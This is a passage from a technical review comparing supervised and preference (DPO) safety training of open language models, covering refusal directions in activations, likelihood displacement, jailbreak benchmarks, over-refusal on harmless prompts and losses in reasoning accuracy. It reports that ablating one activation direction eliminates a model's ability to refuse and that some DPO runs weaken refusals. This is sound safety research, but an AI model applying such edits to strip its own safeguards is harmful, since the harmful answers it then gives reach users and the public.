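Perpendicular directions also need not be separate mechanisms. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which used a different method to search for refusal directions, reports that orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent under intervention. In the trained Llama model, Pan and colleagues traced how much each direction at layer 14 contributed to L25-C1, the dominant direction at layer 25. They obtained relevance scores of 0.517 for L14-C1, −0.108 for L14-C2 and 0.086 for L14-C6. An edit at layer 14 can therefore change the dominant direction at layer 25.

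*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) applies the same decomposition to changes in a model's weights, with randomly chosen singular vectors as a control. The conclusion in its title is a reason for caution about any claim that safety has its own directions, although a result about weights may not apply to activations, which are a different space.

### The table in full

Alpaca perplexities are hard to judge on their own, so the table below also gives the change in loss, in nats per token, and the percentage change in perplexity, each compared with both the original model and the SFT model. The last column describes how safety changed.

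| Model | Perplexity | Change from original | Change from SFT | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.10 | – | +0.075 nats (+7.7%) | Answers many jailbreaks |
| SFT | 6.59 | −0.075 nats (−7.2%) | – | Stops nearly all jailbreaks |
| SFT, L25-C1 removed | 7.04 | −0.008 nats (−0.8%) | +0.066 nats (+6.8%) | Ability to refuse eliminated |
| SFT, L14-C6 removed | 7.32 | +0.031 nats (+3.1%) | +0.105 nats (+11.1%) | Lost for one jailbreak, kept for the others |
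| SFT, non-dominant directions removed | 7.23 | +0.018 nats (+1.8%) | +0.093 nats (+9.7%) | Weaker |
| DPO | 8.42 | +0.171 nats (+18.6%) | +0.245 nats (+27.8%) | Stops nearly all known jailbreaks |

The figure for DPO, for example, is log(8.42/7.10), or 0.171 nats. On average, the DPO model gives each token of an Alpaca answer about 84% of the probability the original model gave it. The original model's perplexity of 7.10 is plausible, since the loss Arditi and colleagues report on Alpaca for the slightly older Llama 3 8B Instruct converts to a perplexity of 6.8.

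### What the interventions took away

Pan and colleagues conclude that their interventions "generally preserve the model's foundational capabilities while improving safety alignment". The claim about improving safety alignment doesn't fit their experiments, because all three interventions removed something that safety training had added and made the model refuse less. Elsewhere they describe the result more accurately, as evidence that removing refusal does not degrade overall performance.

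Removing the dominant direction, L25-C1, eliminated the SFT model's ability to refuse. It also moved perplexity from 6.59 back to 7.04, almost nine-tenths of the way to the original model's 7.10. The edited model's perplexity is close to the original's because the edit undid much of the training, including the safety it had added.

The choice of baseline also makes the interventions look better. They started from the SFT model and raised its loss by 0.066 to 0.105 nats. DPO, which made its model safer, raised loss by 0.171 nats if it started from the original model. The largest increase from an intervention is then about three-fifths of DPO's, a much smaller advantage than the perplexities of 7.32 and 8.42 suggest.

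Removing L14-C6 or the non-dominant directions also left perplexity slightly above the original model's. If those edits had only reversed part of the training, perplexity should have been between 6.59 and 7.10. Some of the rise probably comes from the edit itself, which changes activations on every prompt, including harmless ones. This side effect should vary with the strength of the edit. The README of the code repository, *safety residual space*, recommends trying several components and strengths because the intervention is sensitive to both, but the table gives only one perplexity per intervention and doesn't state the strength.

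The table offers mild support for the claim that a model can lose refusal without much loss of fluency. It has no row that tests the broader question of whether a direction can make a model safer with little loss of general ability. That test would require shifting the original model's activations towards refusal and measuring both harmful answers and perplexity.

### Labels or written refusals

The comparison between SFT and DPO has a different problem because it is unclear whether Pan and colleagues trained the SFT model on written refusals, as their main text suggests, or on labels, as their appendix states.

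*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper they cite for this recipe, supports the appendix. It describes a model trained to moderate conversations between people and chatbots. The model outputs the single token "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", lists the codes of the violated categories on a new line.

If the SFT model learned the same task, the two runs differ in much more than their loss functions, because a label takes a few tokens and a written response can take hundreds. If labels averaged three tokens and responses 200, SFT would have trained on about 8,000 target tokens and DPO on about a million, counting both responses in each pair. DPO had far more opportunity to change how the model writes, so its higher perplexity can't be attributed to preference training in general. Part of the increase may also reflect a change of style rather than a loss of ability.

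The label format would also affect the residual space. Pan and colleagues measured the shift at the first token of the response, where a classifier chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", so the dominant direction might partly be the direction that separates those two words. This would help explain why it predicts the model's output so well, and it would make L25-C1 less reliable evidence of how a chat model refuses.

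Two results for a jailbreak that scrambles the text of a request fit the label reading. Before the model had seen any examples of this jailbreak, the pass rate in the main text is 78%, while the harmfulness score in the appendix is zero. Both can be true if "pass" means that a classifier failed to flag the prompt, and a chat model gave no harmful answer because it couldn't understand the prompt.

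But label training makes the SFT perplexity of 6.59 harder to explain. A model that has learned to reply with a label should be worse at predicting an ordinary answer, at least at its first token. If an Alpaca answer has 60 tokens and training makes the correct first token a hundred times less probable, this alone adds log(100)/60, or 0.077 nats per token, and raises perplexity by 8%. The SFT model's perplexity instead fell by 7%. Either the model produced labels only on prompts that resembled its training data, or its predictions for the rest of each answer improved by about 0.15 nats per token, which would be odd after training on labels.

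A third possibility is that the SFT checkpoint started from a different model. Several example commands in *safety residual space* name Llama-Guard-3-8B as its base model, while another names Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base for what appears to be the same checkpoint. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, this classifier was fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, not from the Instruct model. If SFT started from Llama Guard, the drop from 7.10 to 6.59 comes from comparing two different models and is weak evidence about the effect of training. If SFT started from the Instruct model and only the analysis used Llama Guard, the fitted shift would include every difference between those two models, making the directions in the table even harder to interpret.

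The commands may contain the wrong name. Anyone with the public weights could help resolve this by measuring Llama Guard 3's own perplexity on Alpaca. A value near 6.6 would suggest that SFT had little to do with the apparent improvement.

### How the trained models handled harmless prompts

Pan and colleagues also report how the models handled the 480 harmless OR-Bench prompts kept for testing. For harmful requests, they used a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the harmfulness of the answer, and they tested every jailbreak on 60 requests that the models had not seen. The results for the largest training setting are:

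| | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, harmless prompts (higher is better) | 0.957 | 0.881 | 0.983 | 0.978 |
| Harmfulness, average over seven jailbreaks | 0.334 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Harmfulness, an eighth and more resistant jailbreak | 0.677 | 0.031 | 0.213 | 0.142 |

The ranking on harmless prompts reverses the ranking by perplexity. DPO had the highest perplexity and the best OR-Bench score, while SFT had the lowest perplexity and the worst OR-Bench score. The gap of about ten points between their OR-Bench scores is too large to be sampling error, since the 95% margin for a difference between two such scores on 480 prompts is at most about three points. DPO also scored higher than SFT at every smaller training setting, but by only one to two points. SFT's score fell sharply, from 0.963 to 0.881, only when the number of disguised requests rose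 from 80 to 160.

So if the DPO model was less capable, it was not because it had started refusing harmless requests. OR-Bench doesn't show whether the model's answers were worse, because it tests willingness to answer more than knowledge. A model that answered every prompt incorrectly could still score well.

The label problem affects this comparison too. The correct response to a harmless prompt is an answer if the model is a chat model, but the word "safe" if it is a classifier. *safety residual space* lists a set of SFT results based on the "risk type identifier" the model generates, so the score of 0.881 may be the accuracy of its verdicts. If so, the low harmfulness scores for SFT also need caution, because a one-word verdict contains no dangerous instructions even if it is wrong.

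The DPO and SFT models have nearly equal harmfulness scores on seven jailbreaks, but on the eighth the DPO model scores 0.213 and the SFT model 0.031. With 60 requests, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.11, so the difference is probably real. By these figures, the DPO model had higher perplexity and was somewhat less safe, but it made fewer mistakes on harmless prompts.

Over all eight jailbreaks, the average harmfulness score in the appendix tables is 0.38 before training, 0.004 after SFT and 0.03 after DPO. These averages also differ from the headline result of Pan and colleagues, a fall from 0.65 to 0.05, which probably covers a different selection of attacks.

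### Which DPO model, and how precise a figure

Pan and colleagues trained two kinds of DPO model, one directly from the original model and one from the SFT checkpoint, but the perplexity table has only one row marked "DPO". If that row is for the first kind, DPO raised log-perplexity by 0.171 nats. If it is for the second, perplexity was 6.59 before DPO, and DPO raised it by 28% (0.245 nats in log-perplexity). The first kind is more likely, because the DPO training script in *safety residual space* contains no reference to an SFT checkpoint.

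The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning with a new subtitle. Neither the proceedings page nor the repository's README includes a correction, so the questions about the labels, the base model and the DPO row remain open.

The table also has no error bars and doesn't give the number of Alpaca examples used. These omissions matter most for small effects. Suppose the change in loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. With 100 examples, the 95% margin for an average change would be about ±0.06 nats. DPO's rise of 0.171 would be well outside that margin and SFT's fall of 0.075 just outside it, but none of the three interventions would differ detectably from the original model. With 1,000 examples, the margin would shrink to about ±0.02, and of the three interventions, only the removal of L14-C6 would differ detectably.

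The table has only one SFT model and one DPO model, so it can't show how much the result depends on the training run, and more examples would not change that. Pan and colleagues repeated the DPO training on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct. The smaller Llama model learned faster at first than Llama 3.1 8B, while Ministral learned more slowly and less steadily. Pan and colleagues reported harmfulness scores for both models but no perplexities, so the 19% rise after DPO was measured on only one model.

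## Supervised and preference training compared on general tasks

Results are mixed on whether DPO or SFT does more damage to a model's general abilities. There is some reason to suspect DPO, because it can lower its loss while making both responses in a pair less likely, which SFT can't do. When Sun and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same refusals with each method, DPO lowered its scores on general tasks much more than SFT did. In three other comparisons, one of them on the same model, SFT usually lowered scores more. The experiments also used different training data and settings and gained different amounts of safety, which probably explains much of why their results differ.

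### How both responses can become less likely

Take a pair in which the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer, and let β be 0.1. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 10 nats and that of the harmful answer by 30. Then Δ_w is −10, Δ_l is −30, and

$$\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)=0.1\times(-10+30)=2$$

This is the same value as in the earlier example, where the refusal gained 5 nats and the harmful answer lost 15, so the loss again falls from 0.69 to 0.13. But the refusal is now about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less probable than before. If it has 50 tokens, each keeps on average about 82% of its earlier probability. Under SFT on the same refusal, this drop would have raised the loss by 10 nats, and training would have pushed the refusal's probability back up.

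*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the preference loss. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, some responses outside the pair must become more likely. This is harmless if they are other good refusals, but harmful if they comply with the request.

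One cause is that a model represents similar words in similar ways. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation and that token's vector. Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", and DPO trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". If the token vectors are held fixed, a training step moves the activation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (1, 0). Moving the activation by (1, 0) changes the scores by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 85%, 10% and 5%, they become 45%, 2% and 53%. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never" than before, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

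Razin and colleagues saw this happen in real models when they trained each one on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-word responses. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and forms of "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and tokens including "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

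Longer responses add another cause, the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes it in a study of how training on one response changes the probability of others. For example, if a model is at some position in a harmful answer, it might give 80% to one token, 15% to a second, 4% to a third and 1% to the token that the answer contains. A gradient step against that last token lowers its score and raises the other scores in proportion to their probabilities. With a step size of 2, the probabilities become about 94%, 5%, 1% and almost zero. The most likely token gains about 14 percentage points, of which about ten come from the second token and only one from the rejected token.

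At the first token where two responses differ, the push towards the preferred response cancels this side effect, because it acts on the same probabilities as the push against the rejected one. Later tokens follow different text in each response, so nothing cancels it. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the squeezing effect to the updates against rejected answers.

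Later measurements resemble the worked example. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), training Pythia-410M, a small research model, with DPO on a public set of helpful and harmless conversations lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 and that of rejected ones by 26.35. With a β of 0.1, those drops would cut the loss from 0.69 to 0.21. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on both training and test data. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found that on programming tasks, DPO made both responses less likely, while SFT left the preferred one about as likely as before.

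### When preference training weakens refusals

Displacement can cause refusal training to lower a model's refusal rate. Razin and colleagues had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write pairs of answers to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. Both models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on test prompts fell similarly.

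The choice of pairs made the difference. When Razin and colleagues trained on SORRY-Bench's own answers, which came from many models and had labels from human raters, the preferred responses became more likely and the models did not lose their refusals. To predict which pairs cause trouble, they derived a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle s^+,s^-\rangle-\lVert s^+\rVert^2$$

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the sums of the model's final activations over the preferred and rejected responses. If s⁺ is (2, 0), a rejected response with the sum (3, 1) scores 6 − 4 = 2, and one with the sum (0, 2) scores 0 − 4 = −4. The higher the score, the further the preferred response's probability should fall. Razin and colleagues sorted a general preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Models trained on higher-scoring groups always showed more displacement. In the refusal experiment,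 training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made the models refuse more often.

Most safety datasets pair a refusal with a harmful answer. Their difference in meaning lowers the score, but the harmful answer is often longer, which tends to raise it. This makes it hard to predict how much displacement such a dataset will cause.

Displacement doesn't necessarily reduce general ability either. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved scores on general tests, so displacement may be harmless in those cases. Displacement could have contributed to the perplexity of 8.42 that Pan and colleagues measured after DPO, but they didn't track the probabilities of their training responses. Researchers would have to test both methods to find out whether DPO reduces general ability more than SFT does.

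### The same refusals under both losses

Sun and colleagues took 10,000 samples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and used GPT-4o-mini to write refusals. They trained one version of each model on these refusals with SFT. For a second version, they used DPO, with the refusals as the preferred responses and the most unsafe answers in the dataset as the rejected ones. With a batch size of 128, SFT ran for three passes through the data (about 234 updates), and DPO ran for one pass (about 78 updates) with β set to 0.2. They trained a third version with SFT first and then DPO.

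In the table, StrongReject measures resistance to two jailbreaks, and WildChat measures the share of toxic requests the model refused. Higher scores are safer on both. The other columns measure general ability. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on sentences altered to mislead a model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA | AdvGLUE |
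|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 22.9 | 1.9 | 46.3 |
| SFT | 97.3 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 70.0 | 24.6 | 0.7 | 41.9 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 42.8 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 23.6 | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 26.9 | 0.3 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 34.2 | 3.3 | 77.6 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 0.8 | 69.5 |
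| DPO | 63.6 | 41.4 | 63.2 | 73.4 | 31.3 | 1.6 | 74.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 31.0 | 0.5 | 66.9 |

On Llama, SFT and DPO reached almost the same StrongReject score, so their effects on general tasks can be compared at nearly matched safety. DPO lowered IFEval by 26 points and SFT by 10. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the margin of error on a difference between two scores is at most about six points, and the 16-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The gap on MMLU is less certain. The MMLU scores are consistent with a sample of 1,400 questions, which would give a margin of about 3.4 points. DPO's 4.9-point drop is therefore probably real, but SFT's 1.1-point drop could be chance.

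DPO wasn't safer on the other tests either. Models refused fewer toxic requests after DPO than after SFT, and on questions that invite stereotypes, the refusal rate fell from 89.9% to 70.3% after DPO but hardly changed after SFT. This drop after training only on refusals resembles the results of Razin and colleagues. Displacement can't be the whole explanation, though, because on the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) SFT also lowered the rate, from 94.4% to 79.3%, while DPO lowered it to 65.5%.

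The order reverses on Qwen2.5 7B, where IFEval fell by about one point after DPO and seven after SFT. But DPO also improved safety much less, raising StrongReject by 19 points compared with 46 for SFT. The success rate of an attack that automatically searches for a harmful prompt fell from 82% to 32% after SFT, but only to 54% after DPO. If DPO's IFEval loss grew in proportion to its StrongReject gain, it would be about 2.7 points for a gain as large as SFT's, still less than SFT's seven, but the relationship may not be linear. When Sun and colleagues applied DPO after SFT, StrongReject rose by another 5 points and IFEval fell by another 5.

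DPO training used a third as many updates as supervised training, so it may have stopped too early on Qwen. On Llama, DPO lowered general-task performance more than supervised training did, even with fewer updates.

### Lost ability or extra refusals

All the target responses were refusals, with no helpful answers to harmless requests, so a model could learn to refuse almost anything. That would also lower its IFEval score. Sun and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, because they used only the unsafe half of XSTest, where refusing is correct.

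One of their LoRA models, a Llama model trained with SFT and then DPO, resisted nearly every attack, with a StrongReject score of 99.9%, and refused 80.8% of toxic WildChat requests. Its IFEval score fell to 16.8% and its GPQA score to 10.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a model that had only lost scientific knowledge should do no worse. This model must often have failed to choose an option, or chosen one in a form that the grader didn't accept.

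The plain DPO model may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. Its scores fell by 26 points on IFEval and 13 on AdvGLUE, but by only five on MMLU and not at all on GPQA. A change in how the model responds would explain this pattern better than a broad loss of knowledge would. Counting the refusals on IFEval would test this explanation.

### Comparisons in which SFT cost more

DPO had done better in earlier work. In *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2024) ran more than 300 experiments with LoRA and a variant that uses less memory. On the harmlessness data from BeaverTails, another safety dataset, SFT lowered the MMLU score of Mistral 7B Instruct from 53.5% to 51.8%, while DPO lowered it to 52.9%. DPO also improved the model's score for avoiding toxic text three times as much as SFT did. On a set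 of 200 harmful questions, attacks on Vicuna, an older chat model, failed 99.5% of the time after DPO but only 10.5% after SFT.

Thakkar and colleagues also used different settings for the two methods, giving SFT a learning rate four times as high as DPO's and LoRA matrices of four times the rank. Either difference could have made SFT change the model more. The version of Mistral without instruction tuning became much more toxic after DPO on harmlessness data, so Thakkar and colleagues recommend instruction tuning before DPO.

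*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) test SFT and DPO on newer models as baselines for their own methods. *SafeEvo* uses LoRA for both baselines. In the table below, the rows for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, come from *Safety Instincts*, and the GSM8K rows come from *SafeEvo*. Changes are in percentage points. The attack success rates are averages over 20 jailbreaks in the MATH-500 rows and results on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, in the GSM8K rows.

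| Model and maths test | Change after SFT | Change after DPO | ASR before | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | −4.4 | −2.6 | 15.7% | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, MATH-500 | −22.2 | −3.6 | 4.4% | 13.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, MATH-500 | −42.5 | +0.7 | 15.3% | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | −4.6 | −0.8 | 50.3% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
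| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | −2.6 | +3.7 | 34.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, GSM8K | −2.8 | +1.4 | 39.6% | 0.6% | 16.4% |

SFT reduced general ability more than DPO did in all six rows. Shen and colleagues found this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model on which Sun and colleagues found the opposite. In Shen's results, the gap was small on MATH-500, but on the programming test HumanEval, SFT lowered the score by 12 points and DPO by three. Both methods also made answers to ordinary requests worse, according to a judge that compared them with the original model's answers. It preferred the DPO model's answers 31.7% of the time and the SFT model's 19.1%, where 50% would mean no difference.

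Differences in the target answers may explain the contradiction. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, SFT used short refusals written by one capable model. Shen and colleagues describe their SFT baseline as training on human-annotated responses. That training made Llama 3.2 3B less safe, raising attack success from 4.4% to 13.9%, so the responses can't have been a good source of refusals for that model. If they were also worse than the model's own answers on other requests, SFT would have taught it to imitate weaker text. DPO trains on the difference between two responses, so it can do well even when both are poor, provided one is safer.

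Yu and colleagues come closest to comparing the two methods at equal safety. On Llama 3 8B, SFT and DPO reached the same rate on HarmBench and nearly the same rate on AdvBench. SFT scored 3.7 points lower than DPO on GSM8K, which is about the largest gap that chance could plausibly produce with 1,319 questions. SFT also raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused from 0.8% to 18.8%, while DPO raised it only to 2.8%. On Qwen2.5 7B, where both methods brought harmful answers close to zero, DPO scored 6.3 points higher on GSM8K but refused more harmless prompts, 34.8% against 28.4%.

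But the two methods used different data. SFT trained on a collection of refusals, while DPO trained on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, whose safe responses need not be refusals. This difference alone could explain why the SFT version of Llama refused more harmless prompts. The comparison on Mistral is also weaker because DPO left the model much less safe than SFT did.

### Preference training without refusals

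In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained two DPO baselines from each model on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 27,000 training pairs. They trained one to prefer the safer response in each pair, and the other to prefer the more helpful response, whether or not it was safe. Comparing the two separates the effect of safety labels from that of preference training, although the paper has no plain SFT model to compare them with.

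| Model | HarmBench ASR | SORRY-Bench ASR | MMLU | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.5% | 34.2% | 63.8% | 75.4% | 13.4% |
| DPO for safety | 5.7% | 14.8% | 57.8% | 62.6% | 10.7% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 57.3% | 89.1% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 13.8% | 41.9% | 71.7% | 81.7% | 24.1% |
| DPO for safety | 18.3% | 40.9% | 71.4% | 80.7% | 26.1% |
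| DPO for helpfulness | 14.7% | 41.2% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 24.9% |

On Llama, DPO for safety lowered the GSM8K score by 13 points. DPO for helpfulness lowered it by 15, even though it made the model far more willing to answer harmful requests. Learning to refuse therefore can't be the main reason for the loss in mathematics. Something common to both runs, such as the quality of the responses or the training settings, is a better explanation. MMLU, however, fell more after safety training (six points) than after helpfulness training (three).

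Niu and colleagues' most unusual setting is their listed β of 0.001. With a β of 0.1, the 20-nat margin in the worked example cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.13, and the pair then has little further influence on training. With a β of 0.001, the same margin cuts the loss only to 0.683, so training keeps pushing the responses apart almost as hard as at the start. This leaves much more room for displacement, so the Llama result may be weak evidence about DPO at more common values of β.

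Training Qwen on the same data with the same settings barely changed it. Its GSM8K score fell by one point after DPO for safety, but its attack success rate rose on HarmBench and fell by only one point on SORRY-Bench. The small drop in GSM8K is not evidence that DPO preserves general ability, because the training did almost nothing to make the model safer.

Developers can easily miss such a failure if they watch only the training loss. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a one-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese, describes three attempts to use DPO to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. None worked, even with about 28,000 preference pairs. The report explains that DPO's training metrics compare two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates. The harmful answer in a pair can become much less likely than the refusal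 while some other way of complying remains the most likely response. The developers then turned to supervised safety training.

### Which differences follow the method

Displacement is the only effect that clearly follows from the preference-training objective. It appears in models from several families and on several kinds of data, and nothing comparable in SFT lowers the probability of its target responses. The effect on general ability varies too much for the objective alone to explain it.

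Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning can reverse the ranking of SFT and DPO. In the full fine-tuning runs by Sun and colleagues, Llama scored 57.1% on IFEval after SFT and 41.2% after DPO. With LoRA, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, it scored 51.2% after SFT and 59.0% after DPO. The two LoRA models had similar MMLU scores (69.1% and 69.6%) and refused similar shares of toxic requests (42.6% and 43.8%), but the DPO model resisted jailbreaks less well, scoring 87.4% on StrongReject against the SFT model's 96.6%. *DOG-DPO* (2026) also reports a small loss from DPO with LoRA, about one point on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B, whichever of several methods was used to select the training pairs.

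Safety training can lower Qwen's maths score more than Llama's, although other results from Sun, Niu and their colleagues suggest that Llama models are fragile and Qwen models robust. W-DOOR, a baseline in the paper by Niu and colleagues, combines supervised training on safe answers with a penalty on harmful ones. It lowered the GSM8K score by 24 points on Qwen and by only four on Llama. It also made Qwen much safer, reducing its HarmBench rate from 13.8% to 0.5%. Qwen's apparent robustness to DPO may therefore reflect how little those DPO runs changed it. The DPO run by Shen and colleagues is a partial exception, since it made the smaller Qwen2.5 3B much safer without lowering its maths score.

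The best evidence that DPO reduces general ability more than SFT at equal safety is the full fine-tuning of Llama by Sun and colleagues. The best evidence that SFT reduces it more is the LoRA training by Yu and colleagues. Each is a single experiment that tests each method at only one strength. Both papers, like those by Shen and colleagues and Niu and colleagues, use SFT or DPO as a baseline for a new method, so the researchers had little reason to look for the baseline's best settings. For a developer choosing between the two, the data and the learning rate will probably matter at least as much as the loss function.

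All of these results come from open models with at most eight billion parameters, most of them trained on safety data alone. Finished chat models are trained on a much broader mix. In Olmo 3, for example, CoCoNot supplies only about 0.5% of the supervised examples, and most of the rest give the model practice at answering ordinary requests. Training on only 10,000 refusals therefore probably reduces general ability more than including the same refusals in a full training mix.

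## Reasoning accuracy after refusal training

Refusal training can cut a reasoning model's accuracy by more than half or leave it unchanged, and the form of the training examples explains much of the difference. The largest losses come from training on short, fixed refusals that the model did not write. Examples in the model's own style reduce accuracy less, and a few recent experiments found a large gain in safety with no measurable loss of accuracy. Many of the smaller differences were measured on too few questions to be certain, and some models that kept their accuracy began to refuse many more harmless requests.

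### Why long reasoning is easy to disturb

Wang and colleagues point out that reasoning models have no obvious structural difference from chat models. They differ in that developers fine-tune them on long worked solutions or reward them for answers that a program can check. Their skill therefore depends on a learned habit of writing at length, which further fine-tuning can weaken. DirectRefusal doesn't reinforce that habit, because every example stops after one short thought.

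A small drop in accuracy per step also matters more in long solutions. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 99% of the time, it solves the problem 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). If training lowers the accuracy per step to 98%, the model solves it only 36% of the time. For a problem with five steps, the same change lowers the success rate only from 95% to 90%. This calculation leaves out reasoning models' ability to notice and correct their mistakes. However, corrections take more text, so training that shortens the reasoning also gives the model fewer chances to correct itself.

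### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

The creators of SafeChain had reported that training on it made models safer and even raised some reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues tested this on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same Qwen chat model. They used SFT on all the weights, with five passes through 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. For s1.1-32B, this took about ten minutes with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain. They then measured accuracy on GPQA and the share of harmful answers to 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails:

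| Model | GPQA before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful answers before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO 32B | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

DirectRefusal made all three models safer than SafeChain did, but it also lowered their accuracy more. Its losses of 15 to 23 points are too large to be chance, since the margin of error on a difference between two scores is about ten points with GPQA's 198 questions. The SafeChain losses are all within that margin, and the DeepSeek model's loss amounts to two questions. LIMO became no safer with SafeChain.

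s1.1-32B was also tested on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and on MATH-500. Its AIME accuracy fell from 40.0% to 13.3% after DirectRefusal and to 30.0% after SafeChain. Its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 91.6% to 48.8% after DirectRefusal and to 87.4% after SafeChain. After SafeChain, accuracy fell by an average of 7.1 points across the three tests, with a margin of error of about ±8.7 points. The margin is wide because the average gives AIME's 30 problems the same weight as MATH-500's 500. If every question counts equally, the loss is 38 questions out of 728, or 5.2 points, with a margin of ±3.9, so SafeChain probably reduced this model's accuracy.

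The size of a loss can also change when someone repeats the experiment. Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes as in the original experiment. After training, the model again scored 35.4% on GPQA, but it scored 74.4% on MATH-500 instead of 48.8%, although the starting scores differed by only one point. Xie and colleagues limited each answer to 5,000 tokens and had another language model grade it, so the difference may come from the scoring as well as the training.

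Huang and colleagues suggested that the DeepSeek model lost so little reasoning accuracy when trained on SafeChain because a larger model from the same family had written the dataset's reasoning. If so, rewriting safety data in a model's own style should reduce the loss.

### Rewriting the examples in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. They had the model rewrite each example's reasoning in its own words, then the final answer. If a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the rewriting task, they kept the original text instead. They then trained the model with ordinary SFT.

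They compared original and rewritten versions of three datasets on s1.1-7B. The datasets were DirectRefusal; STAR-1, in which a larger model reasons from written safety policies; and R1-ACT, in which the reasoning follows a fixed three-step structure. In the table, average accuracy covers GPQA, MATH-500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The safe-answer column averages results over three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

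| Training data | Average accuracy | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro | Safe answers | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (s1.1-7B) | 57.8% | 81.4% | 28.7% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5% | 10.2% | 11.5% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 65.6% | 20.1% | 96.3% | 1.9% |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7% | 54.3% | 11.0% | 98.4% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 64.4% | 7.6% | 98.1% | 4.8% |
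| R1-ACT, original | 21.1% | 20.0% | 4.3% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 59.0% | 18.9% | 98.4% | 39.9% |

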